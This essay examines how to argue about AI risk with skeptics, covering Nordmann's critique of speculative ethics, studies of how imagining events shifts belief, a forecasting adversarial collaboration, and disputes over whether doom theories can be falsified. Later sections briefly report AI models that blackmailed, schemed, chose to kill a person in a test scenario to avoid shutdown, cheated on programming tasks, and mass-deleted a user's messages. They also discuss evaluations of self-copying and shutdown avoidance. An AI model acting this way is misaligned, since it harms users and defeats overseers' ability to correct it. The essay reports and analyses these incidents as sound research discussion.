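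Nordmann objects to statements that begin with a possible technology and end with a consequence that seems to demand immediate attention. Along the way, the speaker stops treating the technology as merely possible. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional. In his clearest example, he accepts that if people could ever abolish aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant time is complicit in murder. This turns doubt about a forecast into a moral failing, so the listener can no longer decently question the "if".

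Nordmann does not quote anyone who says exactly this, but a campaigner might do the same with AI. She could start from "if superintelligent AI arrives, it could kill everyone" and end with "people who doubt that it's coming are gambling with your children's lives."

Nordmann includes AI among his examples. He mentions proposals to rewrite criminal codes so that courts could hold machines responsible, and he discusses a 2006 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that anyone who described 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that might well be false, and that people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accuses Bostrom of moving from "we can't be certain" to "both outcomes are equally probable", and of shifting the burden of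 proof onto people who see no need to prepare.

The criticism is only partly fair, since Bostrom asked readers to consider the possibility and gave no probability. But his argument does little to help a speaker who wants action, because it shows only that P(A) is above zero, which Victor already grants. Bengio's demand that people who dismiss the risk first produce very strong evidence has the same weakness.

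Nordmann also distinguishes what is physically possible, meaning that it breaks no law of nature, from what people can build. Russell's question about arrangements of atoms concerns only physical possibility.

Nordmann argues that even a speaker who keeps the claim conditional may do harm, because ethical concern is a scarce resource and attention to incredible futures leaves less for technology that already exists. His main example is deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain relieve tremors and severe depression at the flick of a switch. It can also change a patient's mood, and it raises the prospect of people operated by remote control. He thinks imaginary thought-reading machines overshadowed it. Similarly, he says, the dream of factories that assemble goods atom by atom drew attention away from new materials, though few twentieth-century inventions mattered more than plastics.

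The AI ethics critics whom Lovely describes make much the same complaint about talk of extinction. Both complaints depend on how much attention one debate takes from the other, which Nordmann does not measure. A debate about future AI might also attract people who would otherwise have ignored the subject.

His remaining argument is that debates about enhanced humans make no sense. He says people have no standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better if, say, more people resembled Gandhi, so they end up treating a person as a machine with separate parts to upgrade. This argument applies poorly to AI, because people can understand that a superintelligent machine might shut down a power grid without imagining being one.

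None of this rules out hypothetical cases. Nordmann thinks philosophers can learn a great deal from improbable scenarios, provided they don't start to believe them.

### The exception for global warming

In a footnote, Nordmann exempts one familiar conditional from his criticism, the statement that if current warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. People used this statement to ask whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it, rather than to debate the ethics of living under water, and they answered from evidence about the past and present. In Nordmann's view, foreshortening a conditional includes skipping this step, even though present conditions alone determine whether the "if" can come true.

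He adds that the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that warming was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. They did not have to assume any scientific breakthrough or new technical power.

"If capabilities keep improving" resembles the warming conditional in some ways. AI has a measurable record of progress. Nordmann suggests judging whether an extrapolation is reasonable by checking whether someone is now funding research based on the scenario, and much of the field openly aims to build general AI. Many of the proposed precautions also apply to systems that exist or are under development, as the tests in the sample message do.

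Forecasts of warming rest on a physical model that connects greenhouse gases to temperature, but no comparable model connects AI test scores to general autonomy. Russell wrote in 2022 that the field still needed conceptual breakthroughs, and Bengio acknowledged in 2024 that it might. If breakthroughs are needed, a forecast of general autonomy has to assume they will happen, whereas the warming forecast needs no such assumption. A skeptic can therefore accept the trend in test scores and still ask how AI would get from higher scores to general autonomy.

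The AI conditional can be of either kind, depending on what "keep improving" means and what the speaker says next. If she goes on to explain how fast systems have taken on longer projects, what might slow them down, and how we could tell, she is directing attention to the "if", as people did with warming. If she goes on to say that we must therefore decide now what rights superintelligent machines will have, she has foreshortened the conditional. The sample message falls in between. It includes a request for tests, which could reveal whether dangerous abilities are near, but gives no reason to think that they might be.

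The same check applies to a skeptic who says, "If progress stalls, all this regulation will have been a waste." The conditional is reasonable, but the skeptic misuses it if he begins to talk as though progress had already stalled.

Nordmann wanted experts to examine the "if" in public. *Against nanoethics*, a Soft Machines blog post about a meeting with him, lists some of his proposals, including a committee of historians and statisticians to assess the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that technology in general grows exponentially, and a scientific academy's report on whether atom-by-atom manufacturing was a real possibility. People could ask for the same scrutiny of AI forecasts whether they doubt or believe them.

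### Roache's reply, and the cost of looking ahead

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008, and King, Whitaker and Jones summarize her argument in *Speculative Ethics*. Some unlikely developments could bring great harm or great good. People ought to use ethical judgment to work out which to avoid and which to pursue, so they ought to think about future possibilities as well as present problems. If ethicists waited until a technology arrived, science would develop without moral guidance and they could only deal with the consequences.

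Roache also pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can favor preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. Victor used this reasoning to value the tests at $200 million. Roache's reply therefore supports using conditionals about remote dangers, but it also commits the speaker to multiplying the probability of the danger by the harm it would do.

She gave the example of a child trapped in a cave. Most people would be horrified if a rescue team stayed at home because the rescue would probably fail. King and colleagues, who work on bioethics and anatomy at the University of Otago, answer that the rescue may have other justifications, such as parents' confidence that the state will not abandon their children. They then suppose that several children are lost in different caves and there are too few rescuers. In that case, the team should go first where it has the best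 chance of success.

Another of her examples was a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, in case it created a black hole that destroyed the Earth. King and colleagues reply that the suit shows only that the plaintiffs were worried, not that they were right to be. If any nonzero chance of an immense catastrophe justified a ban, chemists could never make a new compound, because it might conceivably destroy the ozone layer.

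Roache gave another example of a future problem that deserves work now, the danger that bacteria will one day resist every antibiotic. King and colleagues object that resistance is already a problem. They cite a report that one resistant bacterium, MRSA, raised mortality by 33 percent during two influenza seasons in the 2000s. The objection weakens her example but not her point, since people would have reason to prepare for total resistance even if nobody had yet died from partial resistance. King and colleagues concede this, and accept that ethics can consider speculative dangers as long as people weigh their likelihood and severity against existing problems.

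In the AI case, this means comparing precautions with one another. Victor may agree that $200 million is a fair price for removing his 1-in-500,000 risk and still prefer to spend the money on vaccines. Nordmann and the sociologist of technology Arie Rip had made a similar point in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009). They discuss the claim that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. They answer that the claim leaves out opportunity cost, the value of whatever else people could have done with the same time and money.

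In 2003 three Toronto researchers warned that nanotechnology was advancing faster than the study of its ethics. Six years later nanoethics had its own journal and more than 100 papers and reports, but Nordmann and Rip thought too much of this work concerned devices such as mind readers. Remote monitoring of patients, which they thought likely to change how people deal with doctors and hospitals, got little attention. They also warned that fear of the most futuristic devices could make people wary of ordinary research.

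Early preparation can be useful even if the forecast behind it turns out to be wrong. The Human Genome Project devoted 5 percent of its budget to ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 its leader, Francis Collins, imagined doctors in 2010 prescribing preventive drugs based on a patient's genes. King and colleagues report that this had not happened on the scale he described, but they think the early work was useful because it helped people write guidelines and laws. They also recall that scientists once thought it was impossible to clone mammals, so confident denials can be wrong too.

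Nordmann and Rip complain that nobody has much incentive to hold people accountable for their promises about a technology. They ask for "reality checks" and open discussion of how good the promises are. They also want people to stop talking about nanotechnology as a single thing, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different questions. This advice suits AI well, because it would require people to say which ability they mean and what evidence shows it coming, instead of referring vaguely to "capabilities".

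Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, took up the dispute in 2010 and proposed replacing "speculative nanoethics" with an "explorative philosophy" of nanotechnology. In a later chapter, he argues that ethics depends on assumptions about the future, so people need to examine what anyone can know about those assumptions. On this approach, people can discuss remote possibilities to clarify ideas and uncover questions without claiming to settle what anyone should do. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, an essay mostly about computing, similarly defends speculation as a way to notice values and raise questions that people would otherwise miss.

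If Grunwald is right, a skeptic can discuss "if AI could do most skilled work unsupervised" purely to learn what would follow, such as which safeguards would fail first, and nobody should take this as a sign that she expects such AI. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School takes the stricter view that examples of idealized technologies can produce theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations. This seems too strict, because exploring a scenario can supply the probability of H given A, and someone who adds a defensible probability for A can then make a practical recommendation. But it is a useful warning to a speaker who has only explored a scenario and wants to end by demanding action.

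### Does imagining a future make it seem more likely?

Nordmann described foreshortening as something speakers do, but listeners may also do it to themselves. If thinking about a possible event makes it seem more probable, hearing a conditional could raise Victor's estimate above 0.01 percent without giving him any evidence.

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether imagining an outcome makes people think it more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated him more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good one were more likely to predict an invitation to a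 major bowl game, but they did not predict a better record.

Some students also had to explain the imagined outcome, but this made no further difference. Carroll therefore attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event's probability by how easily it comes to mind.

Koehler's review of such studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. It offered a different account of why. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. While they do this, they see the problem differently, weigh evidence differently and look for different information, which puts the alternatives at a disadvantage. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true, including following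 a conditional argument, will raise their confidence in it.

More recent experiments suggest limits. In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) had 32 young adults each pick from a list five everyday events, such as a bike ride or a museum visit, that could plausibly happen to them in the next month and five that could not. They then imagined each event three times. The imagined scenes became more detailed, but belief that the events would happen did not change. In a second experiment, belief rose for events that people had been unsure about, but not for those they already strongly expected.

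If AI forecasts work the same way, imagining powerful AI would move an undecided listener more than a firm skeptic like Victor. But Garcia Jimenez and colleagues think people resisted because they could check the events against their own plans and goals, and nobody can check a forecast about AI that way. They also mention earlier research in which repetition made even plainly false statements, such as the claim that the Earth is a perfect square, seem a little less false.

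Experiments on whether imagining large public dangers makes them seem riskier have given mixed results. In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Bø and Wolff (2020) asked some people to imagine living through a specific flood or spell of extreme temperature, and others to think about such events in general. The vivid exercise did not raise perceived risk. Both groups thought about the danger, so this result can't show whether thinking about it at all has an effect. But in an earlier study of terror attacks, the same researchers included a comparison group that was given no task, and again found no difference. They also describe a 2018 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which imagining environmental problems did make them seem riskier. That experiment measured risk as probability alone, whereas Bø and Wolff regard it as a combination of probability and severity.

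In a pilot survey of tourists in Bergen, people who found the consequences of a climate event easier to imagine also thought the event more probable, with a correlation of 0.44. The correlation alone doesn't show that imagining the consequences makes an event seem more probable. People may find an event easy to imagine because they already expect it.

None of these later experiments repeated Carroll's or concerned AI. Together they make it plausible that a conditional argument slightly raises some listeners' estimates of A, especially if they had no firm view before, but the size of the effect is still unknown. Imagining may also affect decisions directly. *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025) found that people who imagined one option were more likely to choose it, and warned that policymakers could bias their own decisions this way. It did not resolve what happens when people imagine several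 options.

A campaigner might welcome a rise in the listener's estimate of the probability that capabilities will keep improving, but nothing she said would have justified it. To find out what the listener really thinks, she can ask for that probability before describing the catastrophe. She can also spend as long on a future in which progress stalls as on one in which it continues. A skeptic who tells a detailed story about the AI bubble bursting should do the same, because the story may make his listeners more confident of a crash without giving them a reason to be.

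## Asking skeptics what would change their minds

If a speaker asks a listener how likely he thinks powerful AI is, she learns how much they disagree but not why. She can learn more by asking what evidence would change his estimate.

Suppose Victor, who gave unsupervised AI a 0.01 percent chance within twenty years, says he would think again if an AI system ran his firm's accounts department for three months without help. The speaker learns that another record test score won't persuade him but that reliability over long projects might. She has found a crux, a question whose answer would change his view. Victor has also committed himself to a standard of evidence, so if such a system appears, he can't easily say that bookkeeping was never a serious test. Asking what would change his mind also shows respect, because it assumes that he has reasons and responds to evidence, but only if the speaker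 is willing to answer the same question about her own view.

### Fixing the standard before the evidence arrives

People often decide what counts as good evidence after they see which side it favors. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen showed this with hiring. Applicants for police chief were either streetwise or well educated, and participants tended to treat whichever credentials the male applicant had as the ones the job required. When participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

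People on both sides of the AI dispute can change their criteria after seeing the results. A skeptic may say that writing good software would show real ability, then call programming mechanical once AI does it. Someone who warns that the next generation of models will cause disaster may, when it doesn't, move the warning to the generation after. If they state their criteria in advance, others can see when they change them.

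But the participants in the experiment applied their criteria almost at once, whereas a criterion for AI may have to last for years, and people can find honest reasons to revise it. A skeptic who named ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 could fairly ask in September whether developers had trained their models on similar puzzles. He would have been more convincing if he had said in March that such training would disqualify a result.

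Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a different remedy in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). People with strong views on the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to stop them from rating research more highly when it supported their own side. They showed less of this bias when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study equally good or bad if its results had come out the other way. Considering the opposite also worked better in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

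A skeptic has to imagine being wrong to say what would change his mind, which resembles this exercise. Part of the benefit may come from the effect Koehler described, in which assuming a hypothesis is true makes it seem more plausible. If so, a speaker who asks only the skeptic to imagine being wrong would bias the conversation in her own favor. Neither experiment concerned AI or asked people to name future evidence, so they support the method only indirectly.

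### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, tried the method on AI risk. In its earlier tournament, in 2022, subject specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term questions) discussed threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion and incentives to share good arguments did not materially change either group's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments for worrying about AI.

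In April and May 2023 the institute therefore brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI for an adversarial collaboration. This format requires opponents to describe each other's views fairly and to agree beforehand on what evidence should change each side's views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

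The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organizers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

All 22 forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive.

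Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics read a recommended series of essays on AI risk and could question experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The participants and organizers produced about 250 ideas. The participants then forecast 33 of the most promising questions, spending about ten minutes on each. They also spent about an hour on each of four more rigorous questions, at least two of which were fuller versions of questions among the 33.

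The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent. The concerned group's median fell modestly, from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics had little to do with that change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4.

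Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each side summarized the other's best arguments well in a closing survey. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the project pointed out one notable gap. The skeptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics thought of extinction as the outcome that needed a long chain of events, whereas the concerned group thought of survival that way.

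The organizers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so an undecided listener might change their views more than these 22 did. The project also had no comparison group that talked without looking for cruxes, so it can't show whether looking for them helped. But it is strong evidence that patient, well-informed discussion alone won't bring committed people closer to agreement.

### What an answer is worth

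A question is a good crux for someone if its answer would change her estimate a lot and she isn't already sure of it. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these two requirements in a measure called value of information. In their example, Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and considers whether AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

| What happens by 2030 | Alice's probability | Her estimate of catastrophe afterwards |
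|---|---|---|
| AI shows these abilities | 35% | 28% |
| AI does not show them | 65% | 15.7% |

If she weights the two later estimates by their probabilities, she gets 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7, or about 20 percent, which is where she started. The rules of probability require this. With U for the catastrophe and C for the abilities:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

Alice can be sure that her estimate will change, and she even thinks it is more likely to fall than rise. But the rise would be larger, so on average she expects to stay at 20 percent. If she expected the news to raise her estimate to 25 percent on average, she would already have reason to believe 25 percent. So nobody can consistently say, "I'm at 20 percent now, but I expect the evidence to raise my estimate on average." The same goes for a skeptic who says he expects coming events to make him even less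 worried.

Since the average doesn't move, the measure records how far the estimate moves in either direction. For a new estimate *q* and an old estimate *p*, the size of the move is

D = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With base-10 logarithms, the rise in Alice's probability to 28 percent has a D of 0.0080 and the fall to 15.7 percent has a D of 0.0027. Weighting these by 35 and 65 percent gives 0.0045, the value that Rosenberg and colleagues report. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so this question is worth about 2 percent as much, which was typical of the concerned group's better questions. The researchers used logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent.

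Even a question about a dramatic event can have no value by this measure. In the project's published data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a participant with the alias Eve gave a 15 percent chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe was 3 percent whether or not that happened, so the question had no value for her.

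The arithmetic also limits what a skeptic can honestly answer. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't give more than a 10 percent chance to news that would raise it to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. A firm skeptic who says that only something very unlikely would change her mind may sound evasive, but to be consistent, anyone at 0.1 percent has to say that about any large change.

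### The crux that narrowed the gap

The researchers also looked for questions whose answers would bring a skeptic and a concerned participant closer together. The best was whether, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI for dangerous abilities. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of participants, some version of this question would remove the most disagreement.

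The table gives the forecasts of the pair for whom its effect was typical.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe at the outset | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Estimate if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

A positive finding would widen the gap between the two, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A negative finding would narrow it, because Yael would become less worried. To combine these cases, the researchers gave a positive finding a probability of about 22 percent, a compromise between Blake's 15 and Yael's 31.5. They then expected the answer to remove about 5 percent of the disagreement, narrowing the gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

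Yael herself expects no change on average, as the arithmetic requires. The gap is expected to narrow only because the compromise gives the abilities a lower probability than she does. So even this crux is mostly a way for the concerned side to learn that it was too worried, if seven years pass without the abilities appearing. Other skeptics would react more strongly than Blake did, but they thought a positive finding very unlikely.

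### What would have moved the skeptics

The table shows each group's median estimates of how likely some of the events were by 2030, and how likely catastrophe would be if they happened. The skeptics' starting estimate of catastrophe was 0.10 percent, and the concerned group's was 25 percent.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: estimate if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: estimate if it happens |
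|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 25% | 25% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
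| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The skeptics would not have changed their risk estimates if prominent people in that field had become less worried. They would have raised their estimates about tenfold if other superforecasters had become more worried, presumably because they trusted those forecasters to have seen good evidence. A worried superforecaster is therefore a better person to quote to such a skeptic than a famous safety researcher.

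Real demonstrations of danger would also have raised the skeptics' estimates about tenfold, whereas long theoretical arguments had little effect. The skeptics had read the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. They accepted that this might happen, but wanted to see a system do it. One skeptic, Gus, dismissed risk assessments based on "thought experiments not evidence".

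Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to take this. One suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory because history offers them no examples, so they may argue at length out of necessity rather than preference. Another accepted this explanation but wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not an exception. The second comment has force, though those records come from questions that resolved within a year or two. Rosenberg and colleagues note that nobody has shown an ability to forecast technology over many decades.

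People may also be bad at predicting what will change their minds. The concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but during the same two months several lowered their estimates because of policy. On the question about AI killing people in two escalating events, the concerned group's median answer was 37 percent after ten minutes' thought and 17 percent after an hour's. The answers after an hour ranged from 6 to 90 percent. An answer from a two-minute conversation in the street is likely to be even less stable.

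### Skeptics who expected powerful AI

Faster economic growth didn't matter to the median skeptic, and most of the proposed milestones for AI's abilities mattered little. One reason is that the skeptics already expected AI to become very capable. Their median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90 percent, compared with 88 percent for the concerned group.

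Suppose a skeptic gives such AI a 90 percent chance of arriving and catastrophe a 0.12 percent chance. Convincing him that such AI is certain to arrive would raise his estimate of catastrophe to about 0.13 percent at most. These figures are medians from separate questions, so they only roughly describe any one person. Most of this skeptic's doubt is about whether such AI would lead to catastrophe, so a speaker who says "if capabilities keep improving" is conceding something he never disputed.

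The skeptics did doubt stronger claims about capability. Some expected a "long tail" of important tasks to keep needing people, as with self-driving cars, and thought machines would need physical as well as cognitive skills to take power. The skeptics also gave a 20.4 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4 percent. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among skeptics and 2045 among concerned participants. The right condition for an argument to this audience would be "if AI gains as much power over people as people have over other species".

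These differences over timing explain much of the disagreement. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in well-being.

| Period | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

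Several skeptics called their own estimates worryingly high. One saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of losing 60 percent of humanity was 1 percent or 25 percent, since both were far too high. A campaigner who wants safety tests might already have this skeptic's support, and could lose it by insisting that he first accept the 25 percent figure.

But superforecasters who spend 80 hours on AI risk are unusual skeptics. A passer-by who thinks chatbots are a fad may think A is very unlikely, and evidence about capability could matter a lot to him. The speaker has to ask which kind of skeptic she is talking to.

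### Have the demonstrations happened?

By late 2025, researchers had several results of roughly the kind the skeptics had asked for. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) lists examples that two prominent pessimists had collected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed, schemed and written self-spreading programs. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic built, models from several developers had chosen to kill a person to preserve themselves. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had regularly cheated on programming tasks.

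None of these examples alone satisfies the project's best crux, which requires all three abilities outside a controlled setting. A model's choice of murder in an invented story is some evidence of how it behaves under pressure, but it doesn't show that the model could survive on the internet while people tried to switch it off. The skeptics' question about power-seeking depended on the developers' actions as well as the AI's. It would resolve positively if a system that had cost at least $10 million did something like hack a computer, manipulate people or take over a bank account, and its developers then tried to disable it. Anyone who brings a skeptic a newer incident, however alarming, should check whether it meets the conditions the skeptic set.

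The project collected its last forecasts in May 2023, before any of these results, so those forecasts can't show whether the results changed the participants' views. The question about the median superforecaster reaching 5 percent would capture the kind of shift the skeptics said they would respect, but it won't resolve until 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. It found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, so neither group can yet cite a better record as a reason for the other to defer.

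### Arvind Narayanan's answer

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, has said publicly what would change his mind. He expects AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades, because systems have to learn from mistakes in real organizations and people are slow to adopt them. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy pressed him on what would count against this view.

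She asked how he would react if, in 2025 or 2026, there were a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that could send emails and book flights, worked out of the box, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He replied that this would be "a big shift" and would significantly change his evaluation. He recalled that when GPT-4 came out, people expected such assistants within a week. Developers then ran into unreliability, high costs, confusion about context, and attacks that hide instructions in the text an AI reads. If they overcame all of these within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how they had done it so fast.

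By early 2026 people were using something close to what Cotra had described. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) reported on OpenClaw, an assistant that acts on its user's behalf without waiting for instructions. The security firm Snyk collected accounts of people who built websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep, or who ran whole companies through it. But Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, said her assistant had suddenly begun mass-deleting her messages. *AI #154*, an issue of a weekly newsletter from the same period, judged that such agents weren't yet secure or reliable enough to run unsupervised, but that it would be a mistake to dismiss them as all hype.

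On that evidence, assistants had become general but not dependable, and Narayanan cared about dependability. Both reports predate the models that greatly changed the ARC-AGI-3 scores in July and September, and his period runs to the end of 2026. Only he can say whether the test has been met, because part of it is whether he would want to use the product. In November 2025 he and people who expect much faster progress wrote an essay on what they agreed about, but agreement on policy is separate from this test.

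He said he would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He would be impressed if developers, working almost entirely in a laboratory, produced a real-world skill such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. And he said he would substantially change his views if he saw AI companies giving their own systems broad authority over staff, purchasing and large sums of money.

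However, the crux that worked best in the institute's project might do little to change Narayanan's mind. He thinks people should assume, partly as a precaution, that every model can escape and copy itself, and should build defenses that don't depend on preventing this. Cruxes differ from one skeptic to another, so a speaker can't learn a particular skeptic's crux from a study of others.

The assistant test is also less informative if no good assistant appears by the end of 2026. Cotra would have little reason to relax, because she worries that companies will use AI mainly to speed up their own research and won't perfect a personal assistant until much later. Narayanan should become slightly more confident in his view, because the arrival of a good assistant would have counted heavily against it.

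He also demanded that people who want intervention name something observable in the real world that rises steadily as the danger approaches. Otherwise, he said, their argument has the same structure as a call for costly preparations because aliens might land tomorrow. He supported Cotra's proposal to measure how companies use AI internally. He was less keen on strict yes-or-no forecasts, which he thinks are too narrow to test a whole view of AI, though people who bet on AI progress or register forecasts rely on them.

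### What would make the other side less worried?

The concerned participants in the institute's project could say what would change their minds. Their median estimate would fall from 25 to 2 percent if most people who had thought carefully about alignment came to agree on a solution that should work in principle. It would fall to 8 percent if someone built a language model that never described violence, whatever anyone typed, and could support this with robust theoretical reasoning. Several participants said the reasoning mattered more to them than the violence, because it would mean that researchers finally understood how such models work.

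A skeptic may not find these answers very satisfying. The concerned team would choose the panel that decides whether anyone has solved alignment. Outsiders could more easily check whether evaluators had found dangerous self-copying by 2030, but a finding of none would lower the group's median estimate only to about 23 percent. Still, the group did say what would count against its view and by how much.

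Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, accuse the best-known pessimists of never saying what would change their minds. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by anything like present methods will acquire alien preferences and, once it is powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about current training methods should predict something about current systems, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that makes predictions only about machines nobody has built "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that in practice no evidence could count against it.

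Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting murder. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that friendly behavior is weak evidence, because developers trained the systems to produce it and many different underlying goals would lead to the same behavior. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

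The comparison is only partly fair, because people know a lot about coworkers, including how rarely they poison one another, but nobody has comparable experience with machines more capable than people. The pessimists still need some evidence for the sinister reading, and they offer the list that includes blackmail and cheating. Barnett and colleagues respond that everything on the list is recognizably human behavior, which suggests that AI has absorbed human drives, not alien ones. They add that such behavior is rare.

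Alice's arithmetic applies to both sides. If Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail by an AI model as evidence for their pessimistic theory, they have to accept that a long period without such incidents would have been evidence against it. Likewise, if Barnett and colleagues take everyday good behavior as evidence of safety, they have to let bad behavior count against it. Calling the bad behavior human doesn't change this, since a superintelligence with a blackmailer's drives would also be dangerous.

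Part of the dispute is about whether we can learn anything about later systems from early ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers get only one try, because methods that work on an AI too weak to resist may fail on one that could win. Their defenders conclude that success in making chatbots polite has little bearing on the attempt that matters. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between the two stages. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle range in which people can find faults and correct them. They cite the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 in following instructions as an example of repair by trial and error.

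Defenders of the pessimists also say that the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to the optimists. If the theory that AI will turn on people and the theory that it will stay friendly predict the same behavior until AI is powerful enough to win, present evidence can't favor either one. A claim can also be true even if nobody can test it in time. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated the demand that only empirical evidence should count.

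These replies leave disaster possible, but they don't justify the confidence of the book's title. If evidence from current systems really can't show which of the two theories is right, people who rely on that point should be unsure, and so should people who are confident that AI will stay friendly. To justify more than uncertainty, the pessimists need a theoretical argument that is convincing without tests, which is the kind that failed to persuade the skeptics in 2023.

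Barnett and colleagues expect a middle range in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but not in most. Both they and the pessimists could say what they expect to see in that range. The pessimists should lower their estimates of the risk if developers keep finding faults and repairing them permanently, and Barnett and colleagues should raise theirs if each repair leads the next system to hide the fault better.

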